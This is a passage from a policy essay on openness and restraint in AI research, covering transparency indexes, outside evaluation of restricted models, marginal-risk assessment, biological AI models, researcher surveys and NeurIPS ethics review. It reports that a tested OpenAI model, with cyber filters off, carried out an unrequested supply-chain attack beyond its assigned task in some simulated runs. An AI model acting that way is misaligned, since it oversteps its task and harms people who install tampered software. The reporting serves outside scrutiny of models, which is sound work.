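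Their criticism weakens the common argument that hazard norms concentrate power. Critics who make this argument have to show that release would spread power, which depends on who can afford to use what the company releases. If Google published the weights of an enormous voice-cloning model, a small university might be unable to run it, while a rival company could put it into a product within weeks.

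### What outsiders can check

The GPT-4 report shows how secrecy limits scrutiny of even careful claims. OpenAI says that it predicted GPT-4's final error at guessing the next word by extrapolating from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. It fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the error and C is the computation, and its graph shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the curve. But the graph gives computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't work out the real amounts or compare the curve with their own models.

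OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4 had seen test questions during training. It found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally got into the training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results. OpenAI was honest about the mistake, but nobody outside the company could have found it or can look for others.

The most systematic evidence on company secrecy comes from an annual index that researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started in 2023. They score companies on 100 things they could disclose about their main model, from data sources to how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen companies an average of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Exame's *Transparência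 das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 edition in October 2026.

The drop exaggerates how much companies changed. The 2025 edition used new and partly stricter criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* also cautions, and it added companies that scored badly. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

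Companies disclosed least about their models' training data, computation, use, and economic effects. Fear of misuse explains little of this, since statistics about how customers use a model would not help anyone build a weapon. Companies have a stronger reason to keep quiet about training data, because copyright owners may sue them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, although this information would reveal nothing hazardous.

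IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal when it wants to. IBM and the next two companies in the ranking sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. IBM's models are also less capable than those of the leading laboratories, so its example can't show that full disclosure would be safe for everyone.

Releasing weights does not guarantee disclosure. The five companies with open models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are far more influential, averaged 30, compared with about 35 for the closed developers. Someone who downloads a DeepSeek model can test it in ways that OpenAI forbids with its own models, but still won't know what data it was trained on.

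The index measures what companies publish, but outsiders can also learn about a model by testing it. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually test their main models extensively but often give too little detail for others to repeat the tests, and only some give outside evaluators access before release. After release, terms of service hinder outside testing. For example, a tester checking whether a hosted voice cloner will imitate a real person without that person's consent has to ask it to do so, and the company may ban the tester for asking.

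In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers asked companies for a "safe harbour". Companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly, or suspend their accounts for it. The proposal places little burden on companies and doesn't require them to release any weights. A criminal could pretend to be a researcher, so somebody would have to judge who qualifies, and the researchers suggested that companies could leave part of that decision to independent reviewers. However, legal protection would not give researchers access to the training data or the weights.

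### Scrutiny of restricted models in 2026

Defenders of restraint reply that a danger can be real even if a laboratory's motive for citing it is suspect, and that a model can be scrutinized without being made public. Several events in 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated an early version. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for Mythos and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The public therefore learned about the model's ability and the test's weakness from an organization other than the model's developer.

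OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a better test because the outside finding was unflattering. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested an earlier copy with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

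This result answers part of the complaint about pretext. OpenAI may well profit from deciding who can use a powerful hacking tool, but a body with no stake in its sales found evidence that the tool is dangerous. The result also shows that a few trusted testers can sometimes learn more than millions of ordinary users, who could not have switched off the filters. However, the institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, and academics without the testers' access could not repeat the test.

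OpenAI has continued to restrict this kind of tool. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users. The company therefore decides which defenders get help. A hospital or small charity may need protection as badly as a bank but be less likely to get approved.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step of an argument. A mathematician can run the check without trusting OpenAI or seeing the model, as long as someone confirms that the Lean version states the theorem correctly. Results without Lean proofs need ordinary reviewers, and OpenAI said they could contain errors.

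So a closed model can produce knowledge that anyone can verify. Claims about the model itself are harder to verify, because a collection of successful proofs doesn't show how often the model failed or how much people helped it. The manuscripts also show the gap between companies and universities. Mathematicians everywhere can use the theorems, but OpenAI chose the problems, and professors could not give the model problems of their own. Most machine learning results don't come with proofs. Whether a voice cloner is safe for public use, for example, depends on how people will behave, which no program can check line by line.

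Companies have promised outsiders more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six technology companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary and legally unenforceable agreement with the White House that provides for outside auditors.

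Embedded evaluators could determine things that outsiders cannot, such as whether test questions had leaked into the training data or whether a company had hidden a bad result. They could also judge whether a company's reasons for secrecy are genuine, since they would see the commercial discussions as well as the safety tests. But there would be few of them, they would depend on the company's cooperation, other scientists would have to trust their reports, and universities would not gain access to any models.

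Shevlane borrows the term "knowledge-control regime" from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner to describe any arrangement, such as patents or military secrecy, that gives people rights and duties over knowledge. If one person has a right to see the data behind an experiment, someone else has a duty to provide it. The September pledges give outsiders permission to look, which is weaker than a right because a company can withdraw it.

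Companies have withdrawn such promises before. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a review in which no company earned more than a C+. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the review's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. The new pledges would be worth more if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval, and if the company could not dismiss them for unwelcome findings.

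## Does academic machine learning produce results dangerous enough to hold back?

Most academic machine learning papers could not do enough harm to be worth holding back. The most serious exceptions are in biology, where universities and research institutes build most of the specialised models. A university group has to assess whether its result could do that much harm before deciding whether to post a preprint, and the evaluators and auditors that companies promised in 2026 will not help it decide.

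The case for holding back a paper depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Showing that it could help a criminal isn't enough, because a telephone directory could too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk from models whose weights anyone can download. It borrows the approach from computer security, where specialists work out who might attack a system and how. The same steps work for a paper if its authors compare it with earlier papers and existing tools.

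| Step | What the voice-cloning group would have to work out |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the method, how, and with what skill and money |
| Existing risk | How much fraud scammers already commit by imitating relatives |
| Existing defences | What banks, telephone companies and police already do about it |
| Marginal risk | What a scammer could do with the paper that he could not do before |
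| Ease of defence | Whether those defences could adapt, and how quickly |
| Uncertainty | Which of these answers are guesses, and what would change them |

Suppose scammers can already get a program that copies a voice from a minute of recording. A paper whose method scores slightly better with the same minute would hardly help them. A paper whose method needs only three seconds would let them imitate people they couldn't before, such as those who have never posted more than a greeting online, even though both papers might report ordinary advances.

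Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against their own steps for assessing risk and found six incomplete. Ovadya and Whittlestone's analysis of voice-cloning scams, one of the seven, addressed every step at least in part. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models have made things worse.

They also admit that their test doesn't weigh the benefits of a release and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The test has a further weakness when applied to papers, because small steps add up. If a hundred papers in a row each cut the length of recording that a voice cloner needs by 5%, no single group would have a reason to hold back, since each paper adds little to the one before. Together, though, the papers would reduce the recording needed from ten minutes to less than four seconds.

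A judgement of marginal risk can also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little danger in the search for software flaws, because attackers already had automatic tools and defenders had better access to their own systems. They noted that their view assumed better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. In 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release while about 50 partners used it to search software for flaws. Anthropic said these partners found more than 10,000 serious ones (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026, *The time window before biological AI spreads*). Mythos is a closed model, but anyone deciding whether to release an open model of similar ability would need a new assessment.

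### Why most papers pass the test

Most machine learning papers change one part of a known method and slightly improve a benchmark score. A criminal who wants a working tool rarely needs the newest method, and may prefer an older one that somebody has already packaged as usable software.

Universities also rarely train the strongest general models, since they lack the computing power of large companies. A language model that a doctoral student can afford to train will usually be weaker than one a scammer can use for free.

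Someone who wants to use a paper to commit a crime still has to build the tool, find victims and avoid getting caught, and other people can intervene at each point. Kapoor and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological attacks. They cite two studies in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be a major barrier, and that it may be more effective to intervene at later stages.

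Even in biology, only a minority of the work is dangerous. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) call for more oversight in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* but accept that most biological AI models so far pose no substantial risk. However, most developers of these models are academics or work at other research institutions, so the gap in computing power protects the public much less in biology.

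### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Research in computer vision, the branch of machine learning that interprets images, has a well-documented path into surveillance, a use that many people oppose. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced that path in a June 2025 *Nature* study of more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* The number of papers linked to later surveillance patents rose fivefold, according to Trinity College Dublin's announcement of the study. Nature Asia places the rise between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

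The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, not their share, so the growth of the field may explain part of it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) describes most of the later patents as usable for surveillance, which is a weaker claim than that anyone has used them for it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that only a small segment of vision research may relate to any particular concern. People often use face recognition, for example, to tag friends in photographs, and software that detects people also stops driverless cars from hitting them.

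Still, the study makes it hard to claim that vision research has nothing to do with surveillance. For a paper to contribute, a company had to turn the idea into a product and somebody had to buy it. Neither step is much of an obstacle when a police force wants the product and the law permits it. Kalluri and colleagues studied published work, so they cannot show what withholding papers would have changed. It would probably have changed little, since each paper made a small contribution and a buyer could wait for the next one.

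Hazard norms also tend to assume that the person misusing a result is a criminal. But a government that buys cameras to watch its citizens is an ordinary customer, so limits on surveillance have to come mainly from law. Researchers can at least be candid about what their methods do. Kalluri and colleagues found that papers often call people "objects". In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Myra Cheng said that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. An author can write "pedestrians" instead without losing anything, and readers can then see what the method is for.

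### Faces and synthetic images

Some studies of faces could do harm even if their results were wrong. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then at Stanford, reported that a program could often guess from dating-site photographs whether someone was gay. They said they were warning the public about what widely available tools could already do, so there was little to withhold apart from the finding itself. A hostile government could use such a program to find people to persecute. Methods that don't yet work well are usually harder to misuse, but a government that wrongly believed the program was reliable might use it anyway and persecute people it misidentified.

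Synthetic images have already caused harm on a large scale. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to sexual images that people alter or generate without the subject's consent. Before open models, people made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used earlier machine learning techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But someone can adapt an open model to make images of a particular person, and people without technical skill can then use that version. Users can also easily bypass an open model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk for these images and that defences would be hard to find.

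Image models can easily be used to make non-consensual intimate images. Many run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally too late to stop them from spreading. They consider it feasible to crack down on versions made specifically for abuse and on the images themselves. One nonprofit, Stop NCII, already coordinates the removal of known images across platforms, though people can still share them in encrypted or anonymous channels.

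This evidence concerns trained models, so it doesn't show how much academic papers contributed. Face2Face, a technique for altering faces in video, suggests that a paper can be published without making its technique easy to use. Its developers withheld the code, and no easily usable product came from the paper for years. Withholding the code seems to have inconvenienced other researchers somewhat without hiding the idea from them.

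### A drug-design model turned to toxic molecules

The best-known demonstration of dangerous machine learning in chemistry came from a company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for its software. For a 2021 Swiss conference on security threats from new research, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues had their model search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. They published the result in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the journal that thousands of researchers had pledged to boycott.

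*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that the model proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted would be more toxic. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that doing this "felt a little surreal" because it was so similar to the company's normal work.

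Nobody made any of the molecules, and the toxicity predictions could be wrong. A weapon would also require producing and delivering a substance, and the software made neither step easier. The researchers published their result as a warning and withheld the operational details. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the result a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

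von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm unreasonable, since the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. This is a good objection about marginal risk. A group that lacked the means to make an existing weapon would gain nothing from a list of new ones. The review places the hazard elsewhere, in how easily someone can redirect a tool built for medicine, and points out that this doesn't depend on whether any particular molecule is as toxic as predicted. That is a fair reason for companies to control access to such software. It doesn't establish that designing molecules was ever the hard part of making a weapon.

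The paper could have given someone the idea of misusing a drug-design model. But the people who ran such models most needed the warning, and many of them had probably never considered the possibility. By describing the outcome and withholding the details, the researchers could warn them without giving much help to anyone else.

### Genome models and the missing viruses

Genome models are a stronger exception. A genome language model learns from DNA much as GPT-2 learned from web pages, by predicting what comes next. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers released the weights, code and training resources, The Microbiologist reports, so they were very open by the usual standards of machine learning.

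Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) from its training data. When people prompted the model for human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. Trump and colleagues add that the omission made it worse at predictions about those viruses. Excluding data avoids part of the conflict with openness, because the developers could still publish the whole model. However, it leaves researchers who study human viruses for good reasons with a less useful tool.

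Other developers have kept human viruses in their data. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents an academic model of viruses, explains why its developers did so and lists some of the precautions taken elsewhere. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* gives another group's reasons.

| Model | How its developers dealt with dangerous viruses |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (website) | Blocked predictions for certain viral proteins |
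| Evo | Left out viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| ESM3-open | Filtered out viruses and other agents on an official danger list |
| Protein Set Transformer | Kept them, partly because only 0.2% of its training viruses infect humans |
| LV-3C and LV-5B | Kept them, because the models analyse sequences and do not generate them |

The last two groups' reasons are sensible, though each group was judging its own work. The distinction between analysis and generation is useful but incomplete, because a model that only predicts the effects of changes could still help someone choose which change to make. One team's decision to leave out viral data also doesn't stop others from using it. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes LucaVirus, a language model that a third group built specifically for viruses.

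When *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* appeared in April 2025, nobody had made and tested a genome designed by Evo 2. That September, a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute posted a preprint reporting that it had done so. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives the peer-reviewed results. The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. It made and tested nearly 300 of the thousands of designs, and 16 worked. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame two strains of *E. coli* that resisted the natural phage the team had started from, while a similar mixture of natural phages did not. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that antibiotics cannot cure.

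The team chose a well-studied phage and a strain of bacteria that doesn't cause disease. Phages do not infect people, and the researchers gave the models no examples of viruses that do, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, the biologist Juli Peretó said the team's precautions went beyond what the law required.

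Other scientists disagreed about how worrying the result was. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, emphasised that few designs worked and that the team had to test each one in a laboratory. He thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models. Víctor de Lorenzo was more concerned about extending the approach to viruses that infect human cells, which might lead to cancer treatments but also to viruses that attack particular tissues or groups of people. Both can be right, because García Ojalvo was describing what the models can do now and de Lorenzo what might follow. A success rate of about 5% is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a smaller one for a well-equipped laboratory.

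The phage study therefore adds little immediate danger, but it weakens the assumption that AI cannot write a working genome. Few developers have prepared for models that can. Hanke and colleagues cite a report on more than 1,100 biological models, of which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Most of those models don't need safeguards, so the figure overstates the problem. But developers cannot recall open weights if they later find that a model did need safeguards. Other people can also retrain an open model to restore some of what its developers left out.

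Hanke and colleagues also answer the common defence that researchers cannot foresee how people will use their work. Many biological models have a specific purpose that their developers know from the start. EVEScape, for example, predicts which mutations will let a virus evade the immune system. That can help people design vaccines, but its developers could tell that the ability was sensitive before anyone misused it. With a general language model, dangerous knowledge may appear without anyone intending it.

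### What novices managed in a laboratory

A working design is useless to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do that work. From June to August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps biologists take to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease.

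Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

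The main result was null, since the chatbot group did no better on the core tasks (P = 0.759). But only nine people in the whole trial completed those tasks, so the estimate is very imprecise. The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting success to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

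Other measures leaned towards a modest benefit. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they mostly needed to see hands-on techniques demonstrated.

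The trial's control group offers some evidence about the danger of academic papers, although the trial was designed to compare chatbots with the internet. The 76 people in that group could use preprint servers, public databases and online textbooks, but 71 of them failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks. They didn't have to buy equipment or materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. Publishing biological research evidently does not by itself enable a beginner to make a virus.

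The trial provides only limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues say their results are not an estimate of the worst case, because newer models and tools built around them may help more. They also deliberately chose beginners, whereas a specialised genome model would mainly help people already skilled in laboratory work.

### What to hold back

These cases give little reason to withhold general methods, such as a better way to train a network or to detect objects in images. Their uses are too varied to predict, and most are beneficial. The surveillance study shows that many such papers can collectively do harm, but a group that withheld one of them would lose the credit without stopping the surveillance.

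Trained models need more thought, because they give an ability to people who could never have built it. Their developers need to consider what an unskilled person could do with the weights that they could not do with models already online. A model doesn't have to be large or advanced to give people a new way to do harm, as the models used to make abusive images show. The group with the voice cloner could publish its paper and release the weights if scammers already had something as good. If its model were the one that needed only three seconds of speech, there would be a reasonable case for keeping the weights private while banks and telephone companies prepared, even if a skilled group could rebuild the model before long.

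The case for restraint is strongest for a small number of specialised biological tools, particularly those that could help someone make a virus spread more easily or evade immunity. Releasing a voice cloner by mistake might lead to thousands of frauds, but releasing one of these tools could contribute to a deadly pandemic. The evidence above includes no documented case of anyone using such a tool to cause harm, and the laboratory work remains difficult. But the possible damage is so large that even a small increase in its probability matters. Developers also usually know before they start that they are building something sensitive, so they can leave out data, restrict access or decide not to build it.

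Most datasets raise more concerns about privacy than about weapons. But Evo 2 shows that data can also determine whether a model acquires a dangerous ability, so a few biological datasets may deserve as much caution as the models trained on them. Collecting virus sequences that anyone can already download poses less marginal risk than publishing new measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous.

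Demonstrations of misuse are the easiest results to publish with some details withheld, because readers can learn that a danger exists without learning how to reproduce it. Such demonstrations can also lead directly to a defence. Hanke and colleagues describe research which found that AI-designed proteins could evade the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. The research also found that developers could patch the software, and that the proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests. Trump and colleagues want developers who delay a release for such repairs to state in advance what must happen before the delay ends, such as an update to the screening system, and to publish an account afterwards of what changed.

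## How have academic researchers answered calls for restraint?

Surveys suggest that academics hold more moderate views on restraint than the arguments over GPT-2 might imply. Zhang and colleagues questioned machine learning researchers in the autumn of 2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. They received 524 responses, from 17% of the people they invited, and 59% of respondents favoured pre-publication review. Most respondents (84%) said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Academics' answers did not differ significantly from those of researchers in industry.

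If the voice-cloning group published its paper but kept the weights private, it would break a rule that only about a fifth of these researchers hold. If it also kept the method secret, it would break a rule that more than four-fifths hold. Most respondents would therefore tolerate restraint that stops unskilled people, but not the kind needed to slow down a team that can rebuild a model from its description. These answers contradict both the view of some defenders of restraint that academics would publish anything and the view of some critics that companies are forcing caution on universities.

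The 59% figure may overstate support for review, since few people would oppose a serious discussion that commits nobody to withholding anything. "Must always" is also a demanding standard, and someone who wants authors to share all but a few dangerous models would not have agreed with it. Five out of six people invited didn't respond, so only about one in ten of those invited is known to favour review.

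### Newer surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes a much larger survey that University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The researchers emailed 99,516 people with AI papers on arXiv and analysed 4,260 replies, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but the replies they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

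Two-thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the real world. A majority also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source, so some people must have agreed with both statements. These views are hard to reconcile because a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer stop anyone from misusing it. Developers could release their models and accept the blame for any harm, but a developer who expected blame might well decide not to release. The researchers deliberately left "open source" undefined and did not ask whether dangerous models should be an exception. Their result is therefore compatible with Zhang's, since someone can want models to be open in general and still accept that a few should stay private.

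The survey also asked respondents for their single greatest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Only 3.4% named a catastrophe such as human extinction, which O'Donovan and colleagues consider a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to such risks. But because respondents could name only one worry, their answers are weak evidence of how many take a particular danger seriously. When they could choose several harms from a list, 59% chose a rise in cybercrime and 77% chose misinformation, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). More respondents might also have named extinction if they could have given more than one answer.

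Tech Brew reports that 54% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 9% thought the opposite, but more disagreed (four in ten) than agreed (29%) that AI should advance as quickly as possible. They answered before models that reason at length became available, so their views may have changed.

Respondents also wanted limits on openness with other people's work. Only a quarter thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators, as did 43% of industry researchers. Someone can therefore believe that scientists should share their models and still think that the people whose work was used to train them should have a say.

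UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, concludes that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in decisions about how to use AI rather than what to research. Many of the researchers Shevlane interviewed also left it to society to decide how AI is used. But if the public is involved only after a release, it cannot help decide whether the release should happen.

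Researchers seem more willing to limit openness when it could hurt their careers. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 participants in machine learning conferences, most of them academics. More than 80% wanted conferences to publish the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% wanted them to publish all the papers they reject. The main reason was fear that the next conference's reviewers would see the earlier rejection and hold it against the paper. About 30% sometimes avoided conferences that publish everything. The survey did not ask about hazards, but it shows that these researchers accept exceptions to openness for reasons much less serious than fraud or disease.

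The respondents to all these surveys may not be typical of researchers in the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to an earlier survey of 2,778 published AI researchers that asked about the chance of human extinction. She told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that people with less email to answer, and people keen to make their voices heard, were more likely to take part. Because response rates were so low, the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern that researchers favor openness in general but accept exceptions.

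### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The field's largest attempt to apply hazard norms began at NeurIPS in 2020. In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues had complained that computing researchers promoted the benefits of their work and ignored the harms. They proposed that peer reviewers make authors discuss both. NeurIPS organisers took up the idea after papers at the 2019 conference caused anger on Twitter.

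One of those papers described a program that generated a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known AI ethics researcher called it transphobic. Another predicted whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or a right-leaning publication. Shevlane, who interviewed one of the 2020 organisers, thinks critics of both papers were objecting to doubtful assumptions, which is closer to an accusation of bad science than to OpenAI's fear that GPT-2 worked too well.

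In 2020 authors had to add a statement about the good and bad effects their work might have on society, though those with very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics specialists. No paper would be rejected for a poor statement, but a thoughtful one might help a paper that raised concerns get accepted. The next year's organisers replaced the statement with a checklist and recruited 105 ethics reviewers.

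| Year | What authors had to do | Which papers ethics reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Add an impact statement | Flagged papers that were likely to be accepted | 13 reviewed, 4 rejected on ethical grounds |
| 2021 | Say on a checklist whether they had discussed negative effects | Any flagged paper | 8 accepted after required changes, 1 rejected on ethical grounds |

By comparison, NeurIPS rejected nearly 7,000 papers for academic reasons in 2021. Other leading conferences, including ICML, ICLR and the main ones for computer vision and language processing, soon adopted versions of the scheme.

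Most authors complied, but with little enthusiasm. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues found that about 90% of the 2020 papers discussed their impact, in an average of seven sentences. When Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed researchers that year, one replied, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others saw the statement as one more burden or felt unqualified to predict effects on society. Some supporters said it forced them to reflect.

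Authors also had a reason to avoid statements that anyone could dispute. An academic who works on general training methods told Shevlane that colleagues wrote that better algorithms might reduce carbon emissions, because they thought reviewers expected such claims. He said it was already hard to convince reviewers that a correct proof was correct, and nobody wanted a paper rejected over an ethical opinion. A few interviewees worried that lawyers and publicity staff would check company researchers' statements, in case a journalist turned an honest admission into a headline.

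Reviewers sometimes discouraged candour. A paper submitted to ICLR 2022 originally said that its work on reinforcement learning was relevant to building machines with general intelligence, which might escape human control. A reviewer complained that this lacked nuance and asked for a discussion of the paper's own implications. The researchers replaced the warning with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact. The reviewer had a point, because one paper on training simulated robots is unlikely to make much difference to such a risk. But the revision gave readers a reassurance that the researchers had not originally meant to give.

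### Why ethics review rarely stopped a paper

Ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to change what they had written. A 2021 NeurIPS paper showed how to identify chess players from their style of play and implied that the method could work in other areas, such as writing. A program that recognises people by their writing might expose anonymous critics of a government, so the conference asked for more discussion of this danger. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in a harmless setting like chess before someone develops them in a riskier one. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and anyone who wanted to identify people could still read how the method worked.

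In another case, reviewers thought a paper on controlling the text that language models write was too optimistic about preventing misuse. The authors copied a reviewer's warning into the paper, and NeurIPS accepted it too.

The GPT-3 paper shows most clearly that ethics review was not meant to slow progress in machine learning. OpenAI had delayed publishing it for fear of speeding up the field too much, but NeurIPS gave it a Best Paper award in 2020.

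Shevlane faults the decision to base the scheme on peer review, because reviewers judge papers one at a time, whereas the effects of AI usually come from many methods combined. At NeurIPS 2019, fewer than 20% of papers were about applications. Most of the rest improved general tools, and the organisers let researchers doing such work say that the statement did not apply. Yet general tools can eventually matter most. In 1986, researchers published the standard method for calculating how to adjust a neural network's weights, decades before anyone could have listed its uses.

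Rejection was also too harsh a penalty to use often. One safety researcher told Shevlane that the most dangerous papers are, roughly, the best ones, because they add the most to what AI can do. A conference that rejected its best papers would soon lose its leading position. Reviewers therefore focused on problems that authors could fix. For example, when one group trained a vision system partly on brain scans from monkeys, the ethics reviewers asked for more detail on how the researchers had treated the animals.

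Even willing authors had little information to offer. Unlike a company that hosts a model, a paper's author doesn't know who is using the method and has no power over them, so the most an author can do is include a warning. One ethics reviewer worried that hospitals might use a method for speeding up MRI scans before anyone had tested it properly, so NeurIPS asked for a note advising against medical use without further study. A careful hospital might heed such a note, but a scammer would have no reason to.

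The organisers could answer that they had a different aim. In 2021 they described ethics review as educational and said they did not want to police submissions. Having to think about misuse may change which projects researchers choose next, an effect Shevlane did not try to measure. This is a fair defence of the statements as a form of teaching, but it gives no reason to expect them to keep a voice cloner away from criminals.

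As a teaching exercise, the statement also came late, because authors fill in a conference's checklist after they have built the model, when they badly want to publish. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) supported compulsory statements but warned that they could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted researchers to think about harm before they started a project.

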